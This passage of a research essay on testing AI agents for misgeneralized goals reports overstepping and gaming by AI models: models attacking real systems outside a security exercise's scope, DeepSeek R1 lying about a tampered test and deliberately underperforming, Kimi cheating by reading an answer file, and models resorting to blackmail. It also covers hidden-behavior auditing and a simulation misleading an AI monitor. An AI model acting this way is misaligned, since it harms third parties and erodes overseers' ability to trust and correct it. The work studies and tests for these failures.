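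The objection is correct, but it applies less to the known failures than one might expect. People who run security exercises already knew about live connections, unclear limits and broken tasks, but nobody had asked what a model would do if it encountered them together. A list helps when people have the relevant knowledge but have not yet applied it to the system's goal.

An evaluator who cannot list every object a robot might break can list a category instead, such as "objects left out of the reward", and then place a few random examples in the robot's path. If the robot breaks most of them, it will probably break others that nobody listed.

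Comparing two independent lists of gaps between training and deployment gives a rough estimate of how many gaps are missing from both. Suppose one evaluator finds 20 gaps, another finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The second evaluator found 60% of the first one's gaps. If the second evaluator also found about 60% of all gaps, the total is about 40. The two lists together contain 32, so about eight are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. Here the estimate will usually be too low, because people with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things, so the second evaluator should come from a different field.

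The system also needs a safe response to situations the list misses. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a vehicle should have an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces it outside its operating domain. An evaluator can test for this by introducing something strange and seeing whether the agent stops to ask. But stopping can also do harm, and Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box. So can other fallbacks, as when the Cruise car pulled over.

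A written list also makes failures easier to learn from. After an incident, the evaluator can check whether the relevant constant was missing from the list, listed but false, or listed but never tested. If it was missing, the evaluator needs to search more widely. If it was false, they need to check the environment better, and if it was never tested, they need to rank the constants differently.

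## Changing one feature at a time to see which goal the system follows

An evaluator can design an experiment for each gap on the list. The evaluator changes the suspected feature so that the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different actions, keeps everything else as it was in training, and watches which action the system takes. For the office agent, one experiment is to request a meeting room when all the rooms are taken.

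### Three outcomes instead of one success rate

In each run, an agent can reach the intended goal, the proxy goal, or neither. Suppose an evaluator tests two office agents, each in 100 runs with a free room and 100 runs without one.

| | Free room: books it | No free room: says so | No free room: cancels a booking | No free room: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 96 | 20 | 76 | 4 |
| Agent B | 96 | 20 | 3 | 77 |

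Both agents succeed in 20 of the 100 harder runs, so the success rate alone doesn't show that they fail in different ways. Agent A finds a colleague's meeting, cancels it and books the room, which takes as much skill as the original task. Agent B loops, sends half-written emails or stops without explanation. Agent A has probably learned the wrong goal, whereas agent B has lost its skill. A better calendar tool might fix agent B's failures, but agent A would just use it to cancel meetings faster.

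Without the runs with a free room, the evaluator could not tell whether agent B had trouble because the calendar was full or because the agent could not use a calendar at all.

Runs that reach neither goal should be checked for a pattern. If most of them end with the same unexpected result, such as a booking at a café across the street, the agent may be pursuing a third goal that nobody had listed. If the results vary widely, it is more likely that the agent has lost skill.

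Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure in CoinRun: dying or getting stuck, and reaching the end of the level without the coin. However, they counted the deaths in training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, so any loss of skill caused by moving the coin would not have shown up. It is safer to record, in the same runs, how often the agent gets the coin, reaches the end without it, and dies or gets stuck. Jiang and colleagues did something similar with robot arms, counting deliveries of the old object as well as the requested one.

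Writing down in advance what each explanation predicts also helps. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson look for a change to the environment after which rival explanations predict different behavior. In one experiment, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had made a test too easy so that nobody could accurately assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 often said no.

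When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, R1's rate of deception fell from 46.9% to 7.4%, while the other models' rates changed much less. If R1 had been lying because it objected to the weapons, it should not have mattered much who had tampered with the test. Aditya and Gerson tentatively conclude that R1 was mainly trying to be consistent with its earlier self.

### A yellow gem or a red line

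In Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line maze, the line was placed at random each time, so no location could serve as a proxy. In the test, the agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 trials. This count excludes mazes where the only path to the gem ran through the red line, because an agent heading for either object would have touched the line first.

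With 102 trials, the 95% interval runs from roughly 83% to 95%. An agent with no preference would choose the gem about half the time, so chance does not explain the result. The agent generalized correctly if the designers wanted it to seek yellow objects, so whether the result is a failure depends on what they wanted.

The two objects also differed in visibility, not just in color and shape. The agent sees a shrunken image of the maze, 64 pixels on each side. According to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, shrinking the image made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. The agent may therefore have chosen the gem in some trials because it could not see the line.

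A rough calculation suggests that this was not the main reason. An agent with no preference might go to whichever object it can see, and pick at random when it sees both or neither. If the objects disappear independently, that agent would choose the gem about 65% of the time, well below 89%. The follow-up researchers also redrew the objects so that both were always visible, and most of their agents still strongly preferred the gem.

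They trained 100 such agents and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes, scoring skill and preference separately. They measured skill by the number of steps the agent took to reach either object, which averaged about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. To calibrate the preference score, they made one object invisible and found that an agent heading for the visible one stepped on the invisible one by accident about 20% of the time. An agent that pursues only one object will therefore reach it first in about 80% of trials, so a score of 80% counts as a full preference.

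When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the gem, which would have looked like a preference for shape. With a blue line, some agents lost their skill. "The agent prefers color to shape" therefore fairly summarized the result for one pair of objects but did not predict the result for another.

These agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training mazes. In another batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. A result may therefore not hold after retraining, so evaluators should repeat the test on the version that people will use. The interval of 83% to 95% reflects only random variation between trials, not these differences between agents.

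### A wall the agent can pass through

In every ordinary CoinRun level, "move right" and "go to the wall" require the same actions, because the wall stops the agent. Langosco and colleagues changed this by letting the agent pass through the wall. If its goal was to reach the wall, it should have stopped or turned back after overshooting.

The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so the true rate is very likely above 97%. The figure excludes runs in which the agent never got that far. Excluding them is reasonable for choosing between two proxies, but it means the figure doesn't show how often the agent died on the way.

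The critic's estimate of future reward peaked just before the wall, so anyone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stay there.

The result doesn't settle exactly what the agent had learned. An agent that had learned to "go to the far edge of the level" would also pass through the wall, so distinguishing that goal from "move right" would require another test, perhaps with the far edge on the left.

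### Replaying a language model from a chosen point

Researchers can easily restart a small game, but some of Anthropic's security exercises took more than a day, and the decisions researchers want to study could come hundreds of actions into a run. A language model's output is also partly random, so the same situation can lead to different actions. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single sample of a model's reasoning is not enough to show what caused a decision.

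Resampling addresses both problems. It means re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded session, often after editing what the model has seen. The evaluator cuts the record just before a decision, edits it, and generates many continuations, then compares them with a second set generated from the unedited record.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from ordinary use. Someone asked Google's model Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a random-number function whose parameters were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them that way. The model gave the wrong range for the numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30, so it had evidently been relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

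Thirty responses per version are plenty for an effect that large but not for smaller ones, because if both true rates are near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 25 percentage points. When building their test questions, Karvonen and colleagues therefore sensibly count an edit as changing the behavior if it moves the rate by at least 50 points and as not changing it if it moves the rate by 15 or less. They leave out the cases in between.

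Rare behavior takes more replays to detect. Anthropic's internal research model backed away from a real company in 5.5% of replays. At that rate, about a third of 20-replay batches would not show the behavior at all.

### What the edits changed in three incidents

Anthropic replayed three of its four incidents, sometimes for a single turn and sometimes for several. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the responses of the outside systems. Anthropic then used a model grader, a language model that classifies outputs, to check whether the behavior had continued.

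| Model | What the researchers added | What they measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Says the target might be real | About 11% | 88% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Acts outside the exercise | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of scope, just before the action | Stops | 0% | 90% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing an established business | Acts on the company's system | 69% | 67% |
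| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acts on the company's system | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | Acts on the company's system | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | A statement in its reasoning that the company was real | Backs off within 10 turns | 5.5% | 100% |

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, signs of a real internet should have deterred it. The researchers added such signs, including details of genuine security certificates, at two points in the record. The table shows results from action 67, when the model was about to commit to publishing its malicious package. At action 58, when it was still exploring, it acted outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, whatever the evidence suggested.

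This counts against an honest mistake but does not rule one out, because a model can say a target might be real without concluding that it is. When the researchers added an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. So the model did have a limit, but it applied it reliably only when the evidence was unambiguous. Such a limit offers little protection outside a test, because real systems rarely include an explicit statement that they are real.

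Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It already described the company as real, so further evidence of that should have made no difference, and it made almost none. The gap between 69% and 67% is a single replay if each condition had 48 replays, which would fit the percentages. Its behavior depended on permission instead. After the notice, most of the remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages. Attempts to change data, get past a login or scan the system fell from about 21% of replays to 2%.

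Opus 4.7 therefore respected limits it saw but did not look for them. In replays of key moments, its reasoning included questions about who owned the system or who had authorized the attack only 1.5% of the time. An evaluation that always stated the limits clearly would not have revealed this.

The timing of a statement also matters. The researchers inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the action, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Each figure could come from as few as 20 replays, so the differences among the last three may be chance, but the drop from 90% is less likely to be. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents and suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a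 course of action because it has already started.

A test that gave the reminder only at the last moment would have made this problem look almost solved. In a long task, hundreds of turns may separate an instruction from the point where it matters, so evaluators should include that distance among the features they vary.

In the most revealing edit, new instructions allowed the research model to end the run with a command, without penalty, if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible and the model justified stopping. When the researchers replayed the record from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When they replayed it from the later point where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within 10 turns in 40% of replays.

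Correcting the model's beliefs had a weaker effect. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it attacked none of the real targets, but it always began searching for simulated targets elsewhere. So the model kept looking for the flag as long as it had no acceptable way to stop, but it would not do whatever it took to get it.

### Edits that change two things at once

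Changing one feature of a text is harder than changing one feature of a maze. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence in each question changed 14.1% of the answers. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

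But any rewording that changes the feature also changes the text in unrelated ways. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with a harmless one, such as a paraphrase that changes about the same number of words. When they applied this to an earlier study of medical advice that had reported effects of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant. The method still detected a clear gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

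Anthropic's results show why such controls matter. Inserting a neutral statement into the research model's reasoning raised its rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%. The 14% rate is therefore the better baseline for measuring the effect of inserting "this is real", though that statement raised the rate to 100%, so the conclusion is the same with either baseline. The scope reminder needs a similar control. Mythos 5 had been working for a long time without any human message, so a neutral message in the same place would show how much of the effect came from the interruption.

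Two of the edits to Opus 4.7's record also differed in more than one way. The notice appeared in the output of the company's system, while the operator's note came from the user and was more forceful. Either difference, or both, could explain the drop from 23% to zero.

Aditya and Gerson tested another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on a task where it had to find a secret number using unreliable hints. It often cheated by opening the file that contained the answer. To see whether the pressure of a formal test caused this, they presented the task as a casual guessing game, and cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning showed that the casual version also made it treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. Removing the pressure alone may therefore reduce cheating by more than the 20 points measured.

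An edit can also fail to change what it was supposed to. R1 sometimes deliberately did badly on a math test after reading that a high score would lead to "unlearning". Aditya and Gerson suspected that it had misunderstood what the user wanted, so they added a sentence saying that the goal was to measure its maximum ability. It still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, which seemed to count against their explanation. In many of those runs, however, R1's reasoning mentioned the sentence but found a way to discount it. Changes that clarified the user's wishes in several ways at once cut the rate to 6.3%. Reading some of the model's reasoning after an edit is an easy way to catch this problem.

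Changing only one feature can hide its effect. In another of their tests, the model Kimi K2.5 was editing an email to investors when it learned that the company's main client was conducting mass surveillance in Myanmar. It warned the investors in 65% of runs. Moving the company's work to Sweden lowered this only to 59%, so the country seemed unimportant. But after the researchers had removed several stronger reasons for concern, the same change cut warnings from 19% to 3%. An evaluator who finds that a feature seems to have no effect should test it again in combination with the other high-ranking features before ruling it out.

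Three-outcome scoring partly guards against these errors. General sensitivity to wording should change outcomes in various directions, while a real trigger should shift runs specifically from the intended goal to the proxy goal.

### Replays that inherit earlier behavior

A replay starts with a record that may already contain bad behavior, and the model may continue that behavior only because it is in the record. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation. The scope reminder's effect fades, which suggests that the limitation is serious.

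Models also differ in how they treat such a record. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested them on artificial transcripts in which an agent had already done something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. Recent models continued the misbehavior much less often than older ones, but they rarely said that the earlier actions had been wrong. A new model that stops the misbehavior may have learned not to continue bad transcripts produced by others. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model would never have started misbehaving itself.

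Comparisons between models can therefore change depending on which incident record is used. When Anthropic gave its models a single turn at key points in the incidents, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time in the Mythos 5 record but almost never in the research model's record. Testing with only one record would have led to opposite conclusions, depending on which was chosen.

One partial remedy is to replay from several points, including at least one before the first bad action. Running the whole task from the start is better, but it takes more resources and requires a convincing imitation of the outside world.

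Evaluators also sometimes insert a sentence into a model's reasoning to see what follows, although the model might never have written that sentence. Macar and colleagues found that such edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling until the model itself produced a suitable passage. The statements inserted into the research model's reasoning, however, had very large effects. Such edits show what a model does once it has reached a conclusion, but not how often it would reach that conclusion by itself.

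### Model graders and the model's own account

There are usually too many replays for people to read, so another model scores them. Anthropic's staff read outputs that the graders had flagged but could not check everything. They trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates.

In one analysis of the replays from action 67, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in about 45% of the unedited ones. In another, it proceeded with its plan on the next turn about 77% of the time. The analyses defined the behavior differently, so both figures may be right, but neither alone is the rate at which the model misbehaves.

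A comparison between conditions can be accurate despite many grading errors. If a grader missed a third of Opus 4.7's attacks in every condition, the measured rates would fall from 69% and 23% to 46% and 15%, and the notice would still appear to cut the rate by about two thirds. But the comparison may be wrong if the edit also affects the grader. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation had already misled one AI monitor, so a grader that decides what a model did should see the model's actions and their results but not its reasoning.

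Asking the model why it acted as it did is a risky substitute for these tests, because its answers may not match its behavior. When researchers asked the research model what it would do if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said in 225 of 300 responses that it would not proceed. In 210 of those 225, it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

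A model's stated reasons can also be genuine without reflecting how much each one influenced its behavior. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its changes to the investor email, it mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law in nearly every run, and ethical concerns in 84% of runs. Yet removing the ethical problem reduced its warnings by 30 points, compared with about 10 points for removing either of the other two concerns. Similarly, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had little influence on whether models resorted to blackmail in the scenarios they studied.

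Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that two small models had special access to the causes of their own actions. They trained each model to predict how edits would change its own behavior, and then trained it on the same kind of data about the other model. The models predicted each other's behavior as well as their own, though larger models may differ. A predictor that used tools for reading a model's internal activity was no better at guessing which edits would matter than one that saw only the transcript.

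Anthropic nevertheless trusts models' reasoning and their answers to questions more than its resampling results, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That caution is fair for new methods, but a controlled edit seems to be better evidence of which feature caused an action, because it doesn't depend on the model knowing the answer or being honest about it. Researchers can still use a model's account to decide what to edit. When Aditya and Gerson made Kimi K2.5 rank its motives instead of listing them, it put human rights first, which agreed with the edits.

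Few people can run these tests on a leading company's models. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, but safeguards on released models would probably block an outsider's attempt to replay it almost immediately. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, and see the complete transcripts or environments.

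## Searching automatically for situations nobody listed

Editing one feature at a time works only for features that someone already suspects. A search program can instead try thousands of situations, keep those where the system does worst, and look for more like them. Nobody has to name the trigger beforehand, but people still decide which situations the program can try and how it scores the results.

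### Search by regret

A low score does not always mean that an agent did something wrong, because some situations allow nothing better. Regret corrects for this by comparing the agent's return with the best possible one:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is a situation (such as one maze layout), π is the agent's policy, V is the average return, and the maximum is over all policies π′.

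The mouse has learned to go to the top left corner instead of the cheese. If the cheese is in that corner, 20 steps away, the mouse gets the best possible return, about 0.98, so its regret is zero. If the cheese is 20 steps away somewhere else, the mouse stays in the corner and gets nothing, so its regret is about 0.98. If walls cut off the cheese, no mouse could get anything, so the regret is zero.

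A search for low return would rank the last two mazes equally. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such a search, mazes with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of the levels it kept for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. Agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes.

Search by regret runs in a loop:

1. An adversary, which is a separate program, proposes a batch of levels.
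2. The agent plays them, and the adversary estimates the agent's regret in each.
3. The adversary stores the levels with the highest regret.
4. The agent trains on levels from the store.
5. The adversary tests the changed agent on old and new levels, and the loop repeats.

An evaluator who wants to test an agent without changing it can skip the training step and examine the stored levels. High regret alone does not show that the agent has a wrong goal, so the evaluator still needs to apply three-outcome scoring to the stored levels.

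### Replaying levels and editing them

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions of the loop, which differ in where new levels come from:

- **Replay** (robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥) draws new levels from the ordinary training mix and keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret. On average, the agent trains on stored levels in one cycle out of three and only tries out new ones in the other two.
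- **Replay with editing** (ACCEL) also makes 12 random changes to each level the agent has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It keeps the edited level if the agent's regret there is high.

Both versions require a value for the best possible return in a level. In small mazes, a program can compute it exactly by finding the shortest path to the cheese. For most real tasks no such program exists, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had achieved in that level during training.

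### What the second theorem guarantees

Ordinary training maximizes average return, while minimax regret training tries to minimize the agent's regret in whichever levels the adversary chooses. Under the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will have an average return in deployment within the same ε of the best possible, for any mix of levels from the space the adversary could search.

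The adversary could have chosen the mix of levels found in deployment, so the policy's regret in deployment cannot exceed its worst-case regret. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in deployment.

With a tolerance of 0.02, such a policy loses at most 0.02 on average, even if every level in deployment is a distinguishing level. The example for the first theorem allowed a loss of 0.8.

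The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst levels.

Another problem arises when the agent cannot see everything relevant. If two offices look identical to an agent, but using the saved payment card is right in one and wrong in the other, any policy must lose something in at least one of them. The agent can then lose up to that much in other situations without making its worst case any worse, so training does not push the agent to avoid those losses. This is why the bound is looser for partly hidden levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement that keeps reducing regret elsewhere once the worst case cannot improve.

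### How well regret search worked

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods taught the mouse to find the cheese when 1% of the levels in the training mix were distinguishing, whereas ordinary randomization needed about 10%. The regret-based methods did better because the adversary selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the mix.

The strongest combination, editing with exact regret, performed well in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. A rough calculation from the training settings suggests that at this lowest share, a run in one of the cheese mazes would draw only about 16 such levels from the mix. Editing could make many similar levels from those few, whereas replay could only repeat them.

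According to the theorem, the share of distinguishing levels should not matter. In practice, every other method failed when that share fell below some threshold. At a share of zero, replay had nothing to amplify, because it cannot find levels that the training mix never produces. The edits in the main experiments could not help either, because they never moved the cheese out of the corner.

In another version, the last edit put the cheese in a random place. The store then filled with distinguishing levels even when the training mix contained none, and the agents learned the intended goal. This is the most encouraging result for an evaluator, because whoever writes the edits doesn't need to know which feature matters. They can let the program change everything in the level description and use the adversary to identify the cheese's position as important.

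Even when the searches succeeded, some trained mice still failed to collect the cheese in certain places. The researchers found this by testing the mice in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 places.

In Keys and Chests, editing with estimated regret did worse than ordinary randomization. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high return by luck, and the estimate of the best possible return is too low. Suppose an agent could earn 2.8 in a level but has never earned more than 1, and earns 1 now. Its true regret is 1.8, but its estimated regret is zero, so the adversary discards the level. Editing probably made this worse by giving the adversary more freedom to follow the wrong estimates.

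The method also worked in this game when it used exact regret, but computing that required comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each level. Nobody could compute exact regret this way for a month of office work.

The search roughly doubled training time. A run in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor, compared with 40 for ordinary randomization, because the agent also had to play levels that it did not train on.

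### Hunting for rare failures in a finished agent

Evaluators were searching for failures in fully trained agents well before this work. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for track shapes that made a simulated car hit a wall and initial standing poses that made a simulated humanoid fall over.

An ordinary test shows only whether the agent failed, so when failures are rare, the results give little guidance on where to search for them. After roughly 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict failures, using records from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often. The search drew many random starting conditions, ran the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the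 agent failed.

| Agent | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes, guided search | Time, random testing | Time, guided search with training of the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | About 6 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | About 76 minutes |

These are medians over five agents of each kind for the episodes, and the times are for the median case.

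Searching for failures makes them look more common than they are, so Uesato and colleagues weighted each failure to correct for this. If the search picks a certain kind of track ten times as often as it normally occurs, each failure on that kind of track counts as a tenth of a failure. With this method, the estimated failure rate for the car was reliably within a factor of three of the true rate after 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing.

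The method is better suited to finding loss of skill than wrong goals, because it assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. The tree-chopping agent's early records, for example, would have contained no warning. The search also drew only on conditions the agent could have met in training, so it would never have moved the coin in CoinRun.

### Finding the likeliest accident

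Adaptive stress testing searches for a whole sequence of events that ends in failure, giving priority to likely sequences because almost any system will fail under extreme enough conditions. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not responding to an instruction. It scored each flight as follows:

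score = (R if the aircraft nearly collide, otherwise −d) + Σₜ log pₜ

R is a fixed reward, d is the closest distance between the aircraft, and pₜ is the probability of what happened at step t. The search uses the distance to measure how close it is to finding a near-collision, and the probabilities to avoid implausible flying. A near-collision was defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

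For each set of starting positions, the program tried up to 2,000 simulated flights and concentrated on the most promising beginnings. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on a laptop, random sampling found none in the same computing time. The starting positions came from a model of encounters likely to end badly, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

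One three-aircraft case resembles an unmodeled feature. The system coordinated aircraft in pairs, so that one would climb while the other descended. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages. The system then gave all three the same climb rate, and they closed in without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem, but the search found it without their help.

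Lee and colleagues also searched for flights in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. Of the 27,000 flights the search returned, 28 met this condition. An evaluator could compare two versions of an AI agent in the same way to look for harm that the latest training introduced.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes how researchers have extended adaptive stress testing to driverless cars and language models. It also notes that these searches do not cover every scenario, so they provide no guarantees about performance.

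The probability term also rules out any event to which the simulator gives zero probability, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no reward can offset it. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that in the aircraft tests, the search chose starting numbers for the simulator's random-number generators instead of controlling each event directly. It could therefore produce only what the simulator might have produced by chance.

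Omissions from a simulator can also cause false alarms. Some simulated near-collisions happened because a pilot suddenly dived or climbed toward another aircraft. Real pilots make this mistake less often because they receive an early alert about nearby traffic, which the simulator did not include.

### Auditors that write their own scenarios

Language models can search a much larger space because they can describe almost any situation in words. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that does this. Each audit begins with a seed, a short instruction describing a scenario or behavior to investigate. An auditor model then writes the setting, plays the users and invents the results of any tools that the target model calls. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the finished transcript.

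The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops the tool. According to its documentation, *Inspect Petri*, a full audit uses more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each. The judge can score 38 aspects of behavior from 1 to 10. An audit typically takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in model usage fees.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with two auditor models and had three judges score each transcript, producing 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for every model tested. The scores depend on how many seeds could provoke each behavior, so unlike the weighted failure rates for the simulated car, they do not estimate how often a behavior happens in use.

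The audits can still expose odd patterns. In the original tests, Anthropic placed models in fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing among routine documents. Some models tried to report the company even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests these models may have been following the pattern of a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. Following the story would be a proxy goal for preventing harm, since most stories about corporate secrets involve harmful ones.

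To find out how often such searches succeed, researchers need models whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

| What the investigator could use | Runs in which a guess was right |
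|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri's default seeds | 30.9% |
| Chat and the best tool tested, in which another model wrote varied prompts | 58.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's result to its fairly narrow default seeds, which mostly covered opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Petri did help with some behaviors that emerge over several turns, such as excessive deference to users, which the investigator identified in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 with chat alone.

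The 58% average combines very different results for different kinds of training. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from examples of the behavior, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also received the strongest training against confessing. A misgeneralized goal comes from experience instead of a written description, so the harder cases are probably more relevant.

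Another auditing tool, the scenario generator in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), works within a fixed set of domains and two kinds of misbehavior, misplaced loyalty and self-preservation. It rewrites each scenario until a second program rates the conflict as sharp enough. That rating measures the scenario, not how the target model behaves, so the generator can produce difficult dilemmas without moving toward the ones this model handles badly.

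An auditor may also refuse to write the necessary scenario. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests whether agents that run computer commands will help malicious users, and reports that existing auditors either refuse to play such users or fail to get the target to do harmful work. As a result, they underestimate the risk. *ANCHOR* is about misuse, but an evaluator looking for wrong goals would face the same problem if an auditor refused to write a scenario element such as a convincing fraudulent email for the office agent's inbox.

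A search that finds no failure is more informative if the same search can find the failure in a system known to have it. Anthropic ran this check on a simplified simulation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated platform. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards attacked it in 38% of runs, which shows that the simulation could elicit the attack. An evaluator of game agents could check a search the same way by first running it on an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place.

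### Features the search cannot express

Each of these searches covers only what its simulator or scenario writer can express. In Cheese in the Corner, the space contains every 13-by-13 maze with one mouse and one piece of cheese. If the mazes in deployment contain two pieces of cheese, or a cat, the theorem's guarantee does not apply. The guarantee covers features that training held constant but the simulator could have varied, not features that the simulator leaves out, which are unmodeled in the strictest sense.

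This is a serious restriction for robots. A search can vary a simulator's friction constant, but it cannot reveal the effects of dust if the simulator doesn't model dust. If simulated people always step aside, the search will never reveal what the robot does when someone stands still, no matter where it places them.

Language-model auditors have a different limit, in that they can miss a situation they are able to simulate if nobody directs them to it. Anthropic regularly audited its models before release with an internal version of the tool it later published as Petri. The tool could have simulated the security exercise missing from the company's tests, but nobody had directed it to do so before the incidents. Once people described the scenario, it readily exposed Mythos 5's behavior.

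The usual reply is that richer simulators and better scenario writers will keep widening the range of situations the search can cover. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention simulators, models that generate whole environments, and "world models" that learn to predict what happens next. They also expect more capable systems to make better adversaries. On this view, the search should improve along with the agents it tests.

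This is partly right. Widening the space gave the maze search its best result, in which agents learned the intended goal even though the original mix had no distinguishing levels. Petri's library grew from 111 seeds to 181 in about three months, and Anthropic's researchers draw ideas for seeds from real incidents and other safety research. But 20 constants on an evaluator's list form 190 pairs, which is more than the number of scenarios in the whole library.

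A larger space also makes the guarantee harder to obtain, because the adversary has to find a situation nearly as bad as the worst one in it. That is feasible with small mazes, but a few hundred conversations cover almost none of what an auditor could write, and nobody can tell how much worse the worst possible conversation is than the worst one found.

Generated scenarios may also leave out the situations that the system under test fails to account for. A world model trained on recordings in which people stepped aside will probably predict that people step aside. An auditor trained on much the same text as its target may omit the same details as too ordinary to mention.

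Copying parts of the deployment environment seems more promising than describing them, because the copies can include features that nobody listed. A real codebase, for example, might contain an expired password or a misleading comment that no scenario writer would have invented. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. This raised the average score on their measure of how closely audits resemble real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. An add-on for Petri, which Anthropic calls Dish, similarly runs tests with a model's real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in use. However, a copy will not include changes that happen after it is made, including changes made by the agent itself.

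Realistic scenarios can also make the search harder. When Anthropic made Petri's temptations less obvious and surrounded them with routine material, some models missed them. An evaluator should therefore record whether the target encountered the feature. Otherwise a run in which the target never opened the relevant file looks the same as one in which it opened the file and behaved well.

### Scoring the situations that the search finds

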